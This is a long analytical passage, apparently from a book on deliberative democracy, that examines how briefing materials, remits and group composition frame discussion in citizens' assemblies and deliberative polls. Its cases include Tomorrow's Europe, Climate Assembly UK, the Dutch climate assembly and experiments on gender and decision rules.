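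Among dozens of opinion questions, the largest change was on raising the retirement age, where opposition fell from 66% to 42%. The share strongly in favour stayed the same, while more people were unsure or moderately in favour. Correct answers to nine factual questions about Europe rose from 39% to 55%. In a group this size, a 24-point fall in opposition is far too large to be due to chance, so something about the event, or the weeks around it, changed people's minds.

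Barisione starts with the setting. The organizer was Notre Europe, a think tank committed to European integration and founded by Jacques Delors, a former president of the European Commission. Aldrin and Hubé, who attended the weekend as observers, report in *Devenir les ambassadeurs de l'Europe* (2011) that the Commission, which is the EU's executive, paid 62% of the cost, or nearly €850,000. The Commission was not neutral about pensions either, since the briefing mentioned that the EU encourages people to work at older ages. Barisione thinks a fairer event would have treated the European institutions, which hosted this one in Brussels, as one interested party among others, alongside pensioners' unions, academics and political parties.

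Notre Europe drafted the briefing with help from other think tanks and civil society organizations, and showed it to four members of the European Parliament, each from a different one of its eight political groups. Aldrin and Hubé accept that the four were balanced between left and right, but not between supporters and critics of the EU. The only Eurosceptic, Jens-Peter Bonde from Denmark, was so mild that Giuliano Amato, then Italy's interior minister, said at the launch event that he liked this kind of Euroscepticism.

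Barisione suggests that the Commission would not have considered any of the four groups' positions illegitimate. This may be true, but the omissions don't follow a clear pattern. They included the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in the Parliament, whose views were hardly unacceptable in Brussels.

The pensions pages looked fair at first sight. They had the neutral title "Challenges and opportunities", described the main pension systems even-handedly, and set out arguments for and against four approaches in facing columns. Barisione's objections concern what surrounded those columns:

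- The opening sentences presented ageing as a challenge with serious implications for the economy, because fewer workers would be paying for pensions and health care.
- The column headed "Facts" contained only two, the relative decline of the working-age population and the ageing of the population as a whole.
- A closing question spoke of the need to avoid "unbearably high contributions and tax rates".
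- Of the four approaches, three would have penalized pensioners. The fourth combined a higher birth rate, immigration and movement between member states, each of which could have been an approach of its own.
- Only the last four of the 18 arguments dealt with fairness, physically demanding work or the risks of private pensions.

Barisione calls this an "economic consequences" frame and then, more pointedly, an "inexorable sacrifice" frame. A reader would conclude that later retirement was unavoidable.

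Some of the booklet fits this description less well, including four of the 18 arguments and another closing question, which raised poverty among the elderly. A second analyst might have given these more weight, and Barisione calls the case study exploratory and merely illustrative.

He also picked the question on which opinion had moved furthest. Anyone who knows that participants became more supportive of later retirement and searches the booklet for a cause will probably find one. A harder test would have analysts who had not seen the results read the materials on every topic and predict which way each frame would push opinion, then compare their predictions with the results.

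### The better argument or the power of the frame

Barisione offers two explanations for the shift on pensions. One comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who hoped that the better argument would win in a fair discussion. Participants may have learned the facts, talked them through, and concluded that later retirement was the responsible choice. The other is that the frame favoured later retirement and swayed some participants.

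Barisione says that only specially designed experiments could separate framing effects from the influence of the better argument. His own method checks whether an event met the conditions under which the better argument could be expected to win, and its aim is "obviously not to measure the impact of framing effects". He takes the conditions from Fishkin, and they include accurate information, a balance of perspectives and a diverse group of participants. Barisione concludes that Tomorrow's Europe seriously violated them, and that when an event does so, his method can refute the explanation that the better argument won.

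This last step goes too far. A one-sided definition of the problem is a reason not to assume that the better argument prevailed, but it doesn't prove that a worse one did. Europe's population was ageing, and people who learned how quickly had good reason to reconsider the retirement age. Barisione accepts that the economic frame may have contained the best arguments available.

Both explanations could be right. A sentence about fewer workers paying for more pensions informs readers who did not know this and directs their attention to cost. To find F, organizers would have needed a second booklet with the same population figures but a different opening, perhaps about how builders can expect fewer years on a pension than lawyers.

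The timing of the shift might help identify its cause. Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Considered Opinions on Further EU Enlargement* that participants answered questions when interviewers first contacted them, when they arrived in Brussels, and at the end. If opposition to later retirement had already fallen by the time they arrived, the booklet would be a likelier cause than the discussions. But a good argument in the booklet would produce the same pattern as a frame.

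### With and without a booklet

A study in the Iraqi city of Kirkuk compared discussion groups that received briefing information with groups that did not. *Details About the Study*, an appendix to the research, reproduces the briefing booklet. The booklet describes a dispute over control of the city among its ethnic groups and between the federal government in Baghdad and the Kurdistan regional government. It reports how many council seats Kurds, Turkomans and Arabs had won and sets out three options: staying under Baghdad, becoming an autonomous region, or joining the Kurdistan region. It lists advantages and disadvantages for each. The listed advantages of joining Kurdistan include redressing the Kurds' historical grievances, and the disadvantages include making Arabs and Turkomans minorities there.

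The researchers expected deliberation to reduce ethnocentrism, which they measured by how much more highly people rated their own ethnic group than the others. In the groups that discussed without the information, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change that could easily be due to chance. In the groups that had the information, it rose from 0.30 to 0.45, a statistically significant increase.

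One would expect this if a balanced booklet had encouraged people to think about the city's future as Kurds, Turkomans or Arabs. The arguments for and against joining Kurdistan both treat the question as one about ethnic groups.

But the evidence is thin. The two increases differ by 0.10, which is only about one standard error if the groups are independent. The researchers tested dozens of other items, so a few were likely to show significant results by chance. The informed groups also began with much less confidence in their own ability to take part in politics, and may have differed in other ways. Nobody received a booklet that described the dispute in other terms, such as oil revenue or public services, so the study compares a frame with no briefing rather than with another frame.

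### Counterarguments and counterframes

Barisione distinguishes a counterargument from a counterframe. Suppose the town's booklet states that cameras deter burglars, and in the opposite column that burglars may move to the next street. The second point is a counterargument, because it still treats cameras as a matter of crime. A counterframe defines the issue in a rival way, for example as whether the council should be able to follow residents around town.

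The weighted average used for the campaign finance experiment shows why counterarguments may not be enough:

support = w × (rating on crime) + (1 − w) × (rating on privacy)

Say a resident gives the cameras 80 for their effect on crime and 30 for their effect on privacy, and cares equally about both. With w at 0.5, support is 55. The booklet's argument about burglars moving elsewhere is a good one, and the resident's rating on crime drops to 70. But after a weekend spent discussing crime, crime also seems more important, and w rises to 0.8. Support is now

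0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62

The resident now considers the cameras less effective at preventing burglary but supports them more. An advisory board could check every claim about burglary and find no errors. If a counterframe had kept w at 0.5, the same arguments would have lowered support to 50.

To find counterframes, Barisione would have organizers first ask political parties, unions, academics and civil society groups, "in what different terms might this topic be thought about?" The organizers would then work out the main framings from the answers. Sometimes there are only two or three. People who represent each framing would speak at the event and help write the materials.

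He also wants participants to have room to question the definition of the problem they were given and propose another. Independent analysts could help early on by suggesting other ways to see the issue. Some initial confusion may even be useful if it leads participants to wonder whether a problem is technical or social, or whether it is about efficiency or fairness.

Barisione's confidence in counterframes rests partly on Sniderman and Theriault's survey about the rally. Chong and Druckman's experiments with strong and weak frames are less encouraging. If population figures are more convincing than a worker's account of aching knees, adding the second frame to a booklet may not change the result much. Organizers would also still choose which counterframes to include. Barisione recognizes that there is little research on competing frames, and that his proposals depend on sponsors willing to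 have their own view of the topic challenged.

He would still rather have too many frames than one dominant frame. This seems right even if the frames do not cancel out, because participants who have seen two definitions of a problem know there is a choice between them.

### Vetting by people who disagree

Fishkin's first answer to worries about bias is the advisory board. A briefing approved by people with opposing views is unlikely to be propaganda for one side. In Tomorrow's Europe, the four politicians judged the draft balanced overall, and the organizers included their comments and amendments in the final version. Citizens' juries can have a similar safeguard. Barisione notes that the Jefferson Center's advisory committees have four to ten members with various views, who advise on the agenda and witnesses but have no power to decide.

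In a Stanford Woods Institute Q&A about a later deliberative poll on climate change, the organizers report that participants consistently rate the briefing materials and experts very highly. J Clive Matthews, a journalist who followed Tomorrow's Europe, judged its materials fair if simplistic in openDemocracy's *An attempt at a conclusion*. He sat in on some of the small groups and did not see moderators obviously leading anyone to a particular conclusion. His main complaint, in openDemocracy's *Did the deliberation deliver?*, was that the 25 pages contained too few facts and statistics to support the competing views.

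This is good evidence that the briefing was not crudely slanted, but much weaker evidence that it was free of bias from a definition of the problem that everyone on the board accepts. High participant ratings don't help either, since people can't mark a booklet down for a frame they haven't noticed.

A board would be a better safeguard if organizers chose some members because they disagree about what the issue is. On pensions, an employer and a trade union may oppose each other on the retirement age even though both think mainly about who pays. A doctor who treats worn-out construction workers might have questioned the opening paragraph.

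### What participants added

Fishkin writes that the briefing cannot anticipate all the questions and concerns the public will have, which is why small groups put their own questions to competing experts. Participants can then raise what the organizers left out. Barisione could not tell whether they had done so, because he was working from documents after the event and, as he says, would have needed to be there.

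Aldrin and Hubé attended and obtained the moderators' guide. Moderators were to tell participants that the briefing was the work of many experts and therefore credible and balanced. They were to raise any argument in the briefing that did not come up naturally, and were strictly forbidden to introduce information that was not in it. These rules stop moderators from promoting their own opinions, but they also keep bringing the conversation back to the briefing.

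Participants did not always stay within the frame set by the briefing materials. In the group that Aldrin and Hubé describe in most detail, two retired German professors defended later retirement on economic grounds. An Austrian woman replied that an academic at a desk might be able to work past 65, but a labourer could not. When the professors then recommended more births to pay for pensions, a German woman protested, in the name of women, against their cold way of looking at the matter.

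During a foreign policy discussion that had turned to the United States, a Hungarian participant objected that his country's real problem was Russia, on which it depended for gas. The group could not agree on which question to send to the experts, so the moderator had to allow a vote, which the guide permitted only as a last resort.

So Barisione overstates his case when he writes that the opening sentences inhibited participants from thinking about pensions in other terms, since at least some people in one group did. The Austrian woman could have found her point among the four arguments at the end of the booklet, but the participants seem to have come up with the objection about women on their own.

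However, little of these exchanges reached the other groups. Each group had to condense its discussion into questions for the experts, who chose which ones to answer, and the group's spokesperson could only read the questions out. Participants whom the Austrian woman had persuaded could still oppose a higher retirement age in the final questionnaire, but people in the other groups never heard her.

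Researchers might be able to find out how common such moments were. Aldrin and Hubé state that nobody recorded the group discussions, but Open Society Foundations, whose institute co-sponsored the event, reports that Fishkin and Luskin later analysed recordings of them. If those recordings survive, researchers could count how often participants described pensions in terms other than cost, and check whether opinion moved less in the groups where they did.

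### Results the sponsors did not want

Sponsors do not always get the results they would like. Agence Europe (2007), in its report on the launch of Tomorrow's Europe, wrote that Notre Europe had developed the poll partly to improve citizens' perception of the EU and its policies. By the end of the weekend, participants had become less keen on admitting new members. The organizers' press release, which Aldrin and Hubé reproduce, gives the figures:

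| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Admit countries that meet all the conditions | 65% | 60% |
| Admit Turkey if it meets them | 55% | 45% |
| Admit Ukraine if it meets them | 69% | 55% |
| More members would make EU decisions more difficult | 52% | 62% |
| A Muslim country would make the EU too diverse | 43% | 41% |
| A larger EU role in pension policy | 54% | 46% |
| A larger EU role in energy supply | 52% | 59% |
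| A larger EU role in diplomatic relations | 55% | 63% |

*Considered Opinions on Further EU Enlargement* says the change in views on enlargement was not what many of the EU's supporters would have expected, and Open Society Foundations calls it surprising. The fall in support for an EU role in pensions must also have been unwelcome to the Commission.

These results make deliberate manipulation unlikely, or at least show that any attempt failed. They are weaker evidence against Barisione, whose kind of frame can have effects that nobody intended. One of the briefing's arguments against enlargement was that the EU had already expanded twice in four years and should now consolidate. Participants may have moved towards that position because the briefing presented it, whatever the sponsors hoped.

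The outcome was also at least partly in line with the sponsors' outlook. Participants moved towards a more active EU and away from a larger one, and many committed supporters of European integration hold this combination of views. Someone who wants the EU to do more about energy and diplomacy has a reason to worry that extra members would slow it down.

The figures suggest that participants did not adopt every argument they read. The briefing also warned that further enlargement would make Europe too different in religion, ethnicity and culture, yet opinion on whether a Muslim country would make the EU too diverse hardly changed. As in Tanzania, though, participants could still have accepted the choice of questions.

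### Who prepared the materials?

Barisione could examine the vetting of the pensions briefing because the booklet named the four politicians. Readers of research on mini-publics can seldom do the same. *Procedural aspects of knowledge creating and sharing in mini-publics*, a paper by Przybylska, Mazur and Tencer for the European Consortium for Political Research, reviewed 159 articles from 1984 to 2021. Only 33 gave information about who had helped prepare the briefing materials, and only eight of those explained why these people were involved. Thirty-one articles covered the procedure for preparing the materials, and eight of those mentioned consulting participants about them before the deliberation.

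Articles most often described the materials' content in terms of "balance" (22 articles), followed by accuracy and accessibility (ten each). Only articles on deliberative polls drew attention to the ready-made policy scenarios that set the options for discussion.

An article may leave out the procedure even if there was one, since journals limit length and some organizers publish the details elsewhere. But a reader told only that the materials were balanced cannot know who thought so, or whether anyone on the board would have defined the problem differently. For the Tomorrow's Europe poll, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has put the briefing, *Tomorrow's Europe* (2007), online in 21 country versions, so readers can check Barisione's reading of the pensions pages against the original.

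## Who sets the question, and can participants change it?

A mini-public's remit is the task it receives, which includes the question, any limits on what it may recommend, and sometimes a list of options. Someone has to set the remit before anyone can write the briefing, and a bad remit is harder to correct than a bad briefing. A participant who thinks a briefing on pensions neglects construction workers can say so and vote accordingly, but one who thinks the group is answering the wrong question may have no way to record that objection.

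Whoever commissions an exercise usually sets its remit. *The Scope of Climate Assemblies* (Elstub, Carrick and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier studies and reports that agendas typically reflect the commissioning body's priorities. Civil society organizations can fill this role as well as governments. Seven of them, including Save the Children and WWF, initiated an assembly of 56 Norwegians that met from January to May 2025, according to Equality by Lot's *The Citizen Assembly for Norway's Future* (2025). The assembly's report, *The Citizens Assembly for Norways Future* (2025), gives the question as how Norway can use its wealth "to benefit the world, ourselves and future generations". An aid charity has an obvious reason to want the question to include the world. The writer at Equality by Lot looked for an account of how the organizations came to start the assembly and found little more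 than their names.

### Questions that assume a goal

On 26 June 2010, nearly 3,000 people in 19 American cities spent a day on the federal budget at an event called "Our Budget, Our Economy". The organizer, AmericaSpeaks, asked them to prioritize policies that would put the budget on a more sustainable long-term path. More than thirty organizations, both liberal and conservative, helped develop the reading material, as Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) describe in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*.

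Critics complained about the sponsor's focus on the deficit. Balanced reading material could not resolve this complaint, because conservatives and liberals were both offering ways to reduce the deficit. Unemployment was above 9% at the time, and people who thought the government should borrow more to create jobs, and worry about the deficit later, disagreed with making deficit reduction the goal.

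AmericaSpeaks seated people at random at tables of about ten, so Esterling and colleagues could test how the views of others at the table affected each person. They did not find the usual drift towards extremes. Participants who thought their discussion was well informed were the most likely to accept policies that went against their initial leanings. This is a good sign about the conversations, although people may also rate a discussion as well informed because it persuaded them. As in the deliberative polls, though, everyone had the same task.

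Climate Assembly UK also began with a goal already set in law. Six committees of the House of Commons asked 108 randomly selected people how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The committees gave the organizers a list of topics and named some that they could drop if time ran short, such as freight transport and direct industrial emissions. When assembly members asked about gaps in the information, the lead facilitators often blamed a lack of time. This was true, but the committees had decided beforehand that freight was one of the topics that could be dropped.

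Members met over six weekends between January and May 2020. On the first weekend, they chose principles to guide the path to net zero, and 77% of those surveyed felt they had influenced the result at least "quite a lot". On the third, after organizers had divided them into three topic groups, they voted on considerations, policy options and "future scenarios". The expert leads supplied the scenarios. Only 29% of those surveyed that weekend felt they had as much influence. Agreement with the decisions fell much less, from 82% to 73%, and Elstub and colleagues found no significant difference in average agreement. People can evidently agree with decisions they feel they did little to shape, so high approval does not show that participants set the terms.

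One member told the researchers that the alternatives in the third weekend had come from nowhere, and refused to take part in the first vote: "I didn't own what was being asked of me." Others added to the agenda. The organizers put up a board where members could list missing issues, and the assembly's work on recovery from COVID-19 began as a suggestion from members. Members don't seem to have had a comparable chance to question the target.

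### A panel that joined a policy already under way

Blue and Dale (2016), in *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change*, write about framing from the organizers' side. Dale was a lead designer and facilitator of a 2012 citizens' panel in Edmonton, Canada. A year earlier, the city had adopted goals that included becoming carbon neutral. It had also hired a consultant to model a low-carbon scenario, and then wanted to know how far residents supported it. Fifty-six randomly recruited residents met for six days and worked from a discussion paper the city had provided.

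The research team wanted participants to be free to go beyond the paper, so it gave them a second background document. But Blue and Dale admit that this document stayed close to the first, treating climate change as a matter of energy and lower emissions. One table facilitator reported that many participants had wanted more than one side of the story, and that some felt the organizers were supporting a particular agenda. Another thought people would have spent less time criticizing the paper if the organizers had presented it as one point of view. A third pointed out that papers from several organizations would have reassured people, but would also have added to a reading load that some already found intimidating.

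By the end, 92% of the panel wanted Edmonton to become a low-carbon city by 2050, and 94% wanted it to carry out the goals and actions in the discussion paper. The panel attached conditions, such as weighing the costs and benefits of each action, and some participants supported a faster and more ambitious scenario of their own. Participants could therefore change the pace of the policy, but had little opportunity to consider a different kind of policy, such as preparing for floods and droughts. In 2015 the city council unanimously adopted a strategy that included the panel's recommendations.

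The panel had influence because it answered a question the city was already asking. That also makes the 94% weak evidence of what residents would have chosen from a wider range of policies.

### The option of not building

Political theorists call it depoliticization when a choice is taken out of political conflict. Deliberation can have this effect by getting people to examine the merits of an issue instead of fighting for their side. Philip Pettit considers this a benefit, since it protects decisions from partisanship and politicians' pursuit of quick approval. Nadia Urbinati considers it a threat, because it cuts the debate off from its social and political context and makes political judgment resemble a court's.

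Luigi Bobbio argued in a 2017 article against choosing between these views. As Pellizzoni (2018) explains in *Framing (De)Politicization in Deliberative Arenas*, Bobbio distinguished where a discussion takes place from what it is about. An assembly can be free of party politics and still have a political discussion. Members of the British Columbia assembly on electoral reform developed their own criteria for judging the options, which is a political act. In Genoa, a public debate about a new urban motorway brought out concerns that nobody had expressed before, and the project changed significantly as a result.

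Pellizzoni accepts this but thinks it misses an earlier and more important step. The organizers in Genoa limited the debate to alternative versions of the motorway. Participants often disputed whether the city needed one at all, and discussed ordinary roads and railways as other ways to deal with congestion. None of this entered the final decision, because the authorities had already decided to build before the debate began. Yet the debate gave the impression that citizens had a substantial say.

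The town considering street cameras shows how misleading such a result can be. Suppose 60 of 100 residents want no cameras, but the council asks only whether to put them at the station or in the market square. If 70 choose the station, the council can report that 70% of residents support cameras there, although most would rather have none. F would not reveal the problem either, because nobody has asked whether residents want cameras at all. The council would have to put that question to all 100 residents.

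Pellizzoni's argument is strong for Genoa, but not every fixed goal removes a choice from politics. Parliament had legislated for net zero, but a British voter who opposed the target could still support a party that promised to repeal it. An assembly on how to meet a target does not harm that debate as long as nobody cites its recommendations as public approval of the target. Similarly, *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI* (2026) describes a 2026 assembly in North Rhine-Westphalia that had to say how artificial intelligence can support independent living in old age. The assembly's recommendations could not establish that people want such support from AI.

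Some goals also go unnoticed because nobody chose them openly. For example, no law required the French conference on genetically modified food to centre on national competition. Voters may not know that anyone made such a choice, and so may be unable to contest it elsewhere.

### What happens without a fixed question

Practitioners reply that a panel needs a definite question for its answer to be usable. The political theorist John Dryzek has argued that mini-publics need an issue with well-defined boundaries. DemNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* advises organizers to start with a question, not just a subject. It also warns against holding an assembly if officials have already settled on a solution and want a "rubber stamp", or if the organizing group has its own approach to advocate. On this view, a good remit limits the issue but leaves something important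 within it undecided.

Blue and Dale's research group tried a much more open remit in February 2014, when 33 people in southern Alberta spent a day discussing water and climate change. The sponsor, the Oldman Watershed Council, had no policy agenda on climate change and gave little guidance. The background document described three ways of seeing climate change: as a problem that people can solve by cutting emissions, as a matter of justice, and as a force of nature that people can do little to prevent. Participants began by standing in the part of the room that matched their view. Almost two thirds saw climate change as a solvable problem, two people saw it as a force of nature, and the rest saw it as a matter of justice.

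Participants then listed their own concerns in small groups, and the facilitators sorted these into themes, which the participants checked. In the afternoon they formed groups around the themes and wrote recommendations. The background material and the guest speaker had both stressed the risk of a long drought, but participants did not treat drought as a main concern, perhaps because floods had hit the province the previous summer.

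Even so, the organizers' choices probably mattered. Social justice became the main theme of the day, although most participants had started with a different view. Blue and Dale attribute this partly to the background document and the opening exercise, which presented justice as one of three options.

The result was also of limited use to the sponsor. Its representative had asked for practical measures that the council could take, but the recommendations ranged from more regulation to "living within means", and many were for other institutions to carry out. The panel had little influence because there was no pending policy decision for it to inform.

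The open question was not the only cause of these problems. The water panel had one day instead of six, recruited people through the council's own networks, and gave its table facilitators three hours of training instead of two days. Some facilitators worried that the recommendations reflected what a few participants had believed when they arrived. With more time, the panel might have reached a usable answer to the open question.

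### A broad remit that participants narrow

Elstub and colleagues propose a compromise in which the commissioning body sets a broad remit on a subject where it wants advice, and members choose their specific questions after some initial learning. In Climate Assembly UK, members could have chosen their questions after the first weekend, when they already reported having learned a lot. Officials would get usable advice and also find out what an informed public considers most important.

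Parts of this arrangement already exist. Members of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate had a say in choosing expert witnesses, and a new witness can introduce a new definition of the problem. In Irish assemblies, a small group of members has advised on meeting plans. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council can commission an assembly on a topic it chooses, but the assembly's members still receive their question from someone else.

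The compromise takes time, and members may not narrow the subject enough or may move too far from what officials want to know. Even with more time, the subject may still be too broad. The French convention had ten weekends and a budget of €5.4 million, compared with £560,000 for Climate Assembly UK, and it still divided its members into topic groups.

### The Dutch assembly that removed the label

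In the Netherlands, an assembly of 175 people chosen by lot met seven times between January and September 2025 to consider how the Dutch could eat, use things and travel in a way that is better for the climate. The question was fixed, but the decree that established the assembly allowed members to pose and answer additional questions if they thought this would help.

Politicians had criticised the question from both sides. In a June 2023 debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), left-wing members of the lower house complained that it was about individual behaviour. Teunissen, of the Party for the Animals, suggested asking why the Dutch consume too much and how to stop emissions from moving abroad. Leijten, of the Socialist Party, wanted to let the participants decide what to discuss. But Thijssen, of the Labour Party, thought the question allowed radical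 change.

In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen Kops* (2025), Kops, of the right-wing Party for Freedom, then the largest party in the governing coalition, objected that the question assumed more climate policy from the outset. Climate minister Hermans had defended the question a week earlier in a written answer, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Eerdmans (JA21)* (2025). The answer said that parliament and the previous government had developed the question together, and that the new government considered it concrete, manageable, close to people's lives and open enough to leave room for policy. The government's Climate Fund provided the budget of €6.18 million.

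The members wrote in their own report, *Advies* (2025), that the question came from politicians but that they themselves would decide what to do with it. They disagreed about whether to keep strictly to climate. Eventually they "peeled off" the climate label and looked for policies that would be worthwhile for other reasons, such as economic security, freedom of choice and quality of life. They reported that many proposals became much less controversial without the label.

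The members had in effect noticed a framing effect in their own discussions and chosen a different frame. This probably helped them work together, since about a fifth had arrived unworried about climate change and wanting less climate policy. Whether it improved their judgment is less clear, because a proposal may become less controversial when people can now see its other benefits or when they have stopped thinking about something relevant to it.

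Both groups of critics could find support in the report. The members blamed excessive faith in markets and wanted the government to take charge of energy, transport and land use, so the question had not confined them to consumer choices. But they also wrote that everything depends on people changing their behaviour, much as Leijten had feared. None of the 23 recommendations has a heading that calls for less climate policy. Members may have rejected that option on its merits, or the question may have discouraged them from proposing it. To find out, the government would have needed a second assembly with a more neutral question, such as how much the Netherlands should do about climate change.

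The members were able to widen the question because they had nine months, the right to add questions, and control over the text of their report. According to the Dutch interior ministry's *Reflectie op instrument burgerberaad* (2026), which draws on an independent evaluation, they also had a relatively large say in which information and experts they used. A single case cannot show which of these factors mattered most.

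The ministry also concludes that the question proved too broad in practice, while the left-wing critics had called it too narrow. Both can be right, because the question covered a large part of life but tied all of it to a single goal. The members thought its three topics, food, possessions and travel, could have filled three assemblies.

Widening the question did not obviously reduce the members' influence. Thirteen recommendations won the support of more than 75% of them and so became formal advice. The government's reply, Kabinet's *Nationaal Burgerberaad Klimaat* (2026), divides this advice into 82 parts. The government accepted 41, postponed a decision on 18 and refused 23. It accepted 34 of the 75 parts on food, goods and travel, and all seven parts on other subjects, promising, for example, a public register of lobbying. But those seven may have been easier to accept. A lobbying register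 probably costs far less than making international trains cheaper than flying, which the government refused to do.

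## Whose framing prevails inside the group?

The Dutch members could drop the climate label only because somebody suggested it and the others agreed. Any frame that a few members bring to a group depends on the same two steps. Random selection may put someone in the room who sees street cameras as a privacy issue, but that person still has to say so, and the rest have to respond. If a lone holder of a frame voices it half the time, and the group takes it up half of those times, the frame will influence only a quarter of the groups that include such a person. Status, gender and the decision rule can all change these odds.

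### Five people choose how to share their earnings

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) recruited 470 students and other residents at two US sites for *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* and formed 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned how many women each group had, from none to five, and whether it had to decide by majority or unanimously.

Participants knew they would later earn money by doing a task, and that their group's decision would determine how much each person kept. Each group had to choose the "most just" principle of redistribution, for society as well as for itself. It could let everyone keep their own earnings, share everything equally, or guarantee a minimum income. Groups talked for 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, and then voted by secret ballot.

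If everyone had spoken equally, each person would have taken up 20% of the time. The actual shares were as follows:

| Women in the group | Majority rule: average woman | Majority rule: average man | Unanimity: average woman | Unanimity: average man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

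Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about 60% as much as the average man in her group. Under unanimity she spoke 87% as much, and the difference was not statistically significant. In groups of four women and one man, majority rule was better for the women. The average woman spoke slightly more than the man, whereas under unanimity he took up 29% of the speaking time.

Karpowitz and colleagues think each rule creates its own expectations about who should speak. A group that needs everyone's consent has a reason to hear from people who are outnumbered. Under majority rule, three people who agree can ignore the other two. Unanimity also helps outnumbered men, but lone men already spoke nearly their equal share under majority rule, so unanimity took them well above it. Under unanimity, a woman's share of the talking hardly depended on how many women were in the group.

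Groups with three women and majority rule don't fit this account. Women outnumbered men, yet the average man spoke over 50% more than the average woman. This may be chance, since there were only seven such groups, or women may need more than a bare majority before their numbers help.

After the discussion, each person privately named the most influential member of the group. In groups with a minority of women, a woman came first or tied for first 13% of the time under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. In groups with a majority of women, the figures were 73% and 53%. Under majority rule, no woman came first when she was the only woman in her group.

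### Who interrupts whom

Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant (2014), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, studied interruptions in the same recordings because speaking time does not show how other group members responded. They counted an interruption as positive if it supported the speaker or completed the speaker's thought, and as negative if it expressed disagreement, raised an objection or changed the subject.

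Under majority rule, about 70% of men's interruptions of women were negative in groups with the fewest women, and less than 20% in groups with the most women. Under unanimity, the number of women made no such difference. Neither men nor women changed how they interrupted men.

In two of the published excerpts, a woman tried to get beyond the options the experimenters had listed, which bears directly on framing. In a majority-rule group with two women, a man told one of them to go ahead, saying that he talked too much. When she began to discuss an unlisted option, he interrupted repeatedly over the next half minute to object to a listed one. In a unanimous-rule group with one woman, several men agreed with her that they needed something between the listed options, and she asked the experimenter whether they could write their own.

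The researchers chose these excerpts to illustrate their results, so they are not evidence of how often such things happened. The coding was also difficult. When a second person coded a tenth of the interruptions, the two coders agreed on whether an interruption was negative 79% of the time, only moderately better than chance. But random coding errors would usually hide such a pattern rather than create one.

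### From who speaks to what the issue is about

A group can treat redistribution mainly as a question of taxes and salaries or of what poor families need. In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert (2014) counted how often people in the 94 groups mentioned children, family, the poor and the needy, topics that American women name as national priorities more often than men do.

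Under majority rule, women used 6.3 such words per thousand when they were in the minority and 15 when they were in the majority. Under unanimity, they used about 11 in either case. Among outnumbered women, 13% mentioned children under majority rule, compared with 46% under unanimity. If two women in a group decide independently whether to mention children, the chance that at least one does is 24% at the lower rate and 71% at the higher rate.

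Women were also less likely to be the first to raise these topics. When women were outnumbered, a woman was the first to mention such a topic in 6% of majority-rule groups and 31% of unanimous groups. If gender had made no difference, women would have been first in a little under 30% of groups under either rule. However, there were only 16 groups of each kind, so these percentages represent about one group and five groups.

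The topics men raised also varied with the number of women in the group. In majority-rule groups with one woman, 19% of men mentioned children and 69% mentioned salaries. With four women, 62% mentioned children and 50% mentioned salaries, but those figures come from only eight men. Children could come up even when a lone woman stayed silent. If each of the four men had an independent 19% chance of mentioning them, at least one would do so in 57% of groups.

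Under majority rule, groups with more women than men also set a guaranteed minimum income $3,580 higher than groups with more men than women. The groups did not differ significantly under unanimity.

This looks like an emphasis frame that came from inside the group. Everyone had the same instructions and list of principles, yet some groups talked more about children and the poor and set a higher floor. But if women tend to want a higher floor, adding women also adds votes for it, and under majority rule those votes decide the outcome. Mendelberg and colleagues controlled for the number of liberals in each group, but liberal women and liberal men may still want different floors. Votes alone could therefore account for part of the $3,580, even if nobody changed how anyone else saw the issue, but they cannot explain why outnumbered women said so little about children.

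Raising a concern also did not always advance it. In majority-rule groups where women were outnumbered, the more they talked about children and the poor relative to taxes and salaries, the lower the income floor the group chose. Perhaps the men reacted against the topic. The study did not assign topics at random, so women may also have pressed these concerns hardest in groups that were already reluctant to redistribute.

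A more direct test of whose framing prevails would have different people introduce the same point. Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, describe a measure like this from Myers's research, which assesses whether a piece of information has the same influence on a discussion whoever brings it up.

### How far the experiment reaches

The three papers analyse the same 94 groups, so they do not confirm one another independently. Karpowitz and Mendelberg's book *The Silent Sex* (2014) also draws on this experiment. Each combination of rule and number of women had between six and ten groups. The paper on speaking time used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a predicted effect. Its central result, that adding women narrows the gap in speaking time under majority rule and widens it under unanimity, would still pass a stricter two-tailed test.

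Not all other studies agree. Frank Bryan, who has studied public meetings for decades, found that women made up a smaller share of the speakers at meetings where they made up a larger share of those present. A 2008 study of deliberation by Hickerson and Gastil found no differences between men and women. Karpowitz and colleagues reply that it treated gender only as a trait of individuals and did not look at the composition of the group, where they found the effect. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Bryan's finding, because he did look at composition.

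Discussion does not always disadvantage people who are outnumbered, either. Karpowitz and Mendelberg, in *An Experimental Approach to Citizen Deliberation*, describe a 2002 study by Simon and Sulkin in which groups of five divided 60 dollars by majority vote. The experimenters split some groups into a majority of three and a minority of two. Players could talk online for at most 200 seconds, and talking led to fairer divisions, especially for those in the minority. These minorities were arbitrary, though, so players had no reason to think one side knew more about the subject, whereas Karpowitz and Mendelberg's explanation is partly that people expect men to know more about politics.

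Status depends on more than gender. All 470 participants were white and non-Hispanic, because the researchers expected race to interact with gender and had too few groups to study both. In their essay for the Social Science Research Council, they call for work on other social inequalities. In Kertzer and colleagues' foreign policy experiments, groups with a hierarchy were about as biased as groups of equals. But that study measured how biased the groups were, and when a leader and a follower share a bias, the decision will be the same whichever of them prevails.

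### Do deliberative polls move towards their privileged members?

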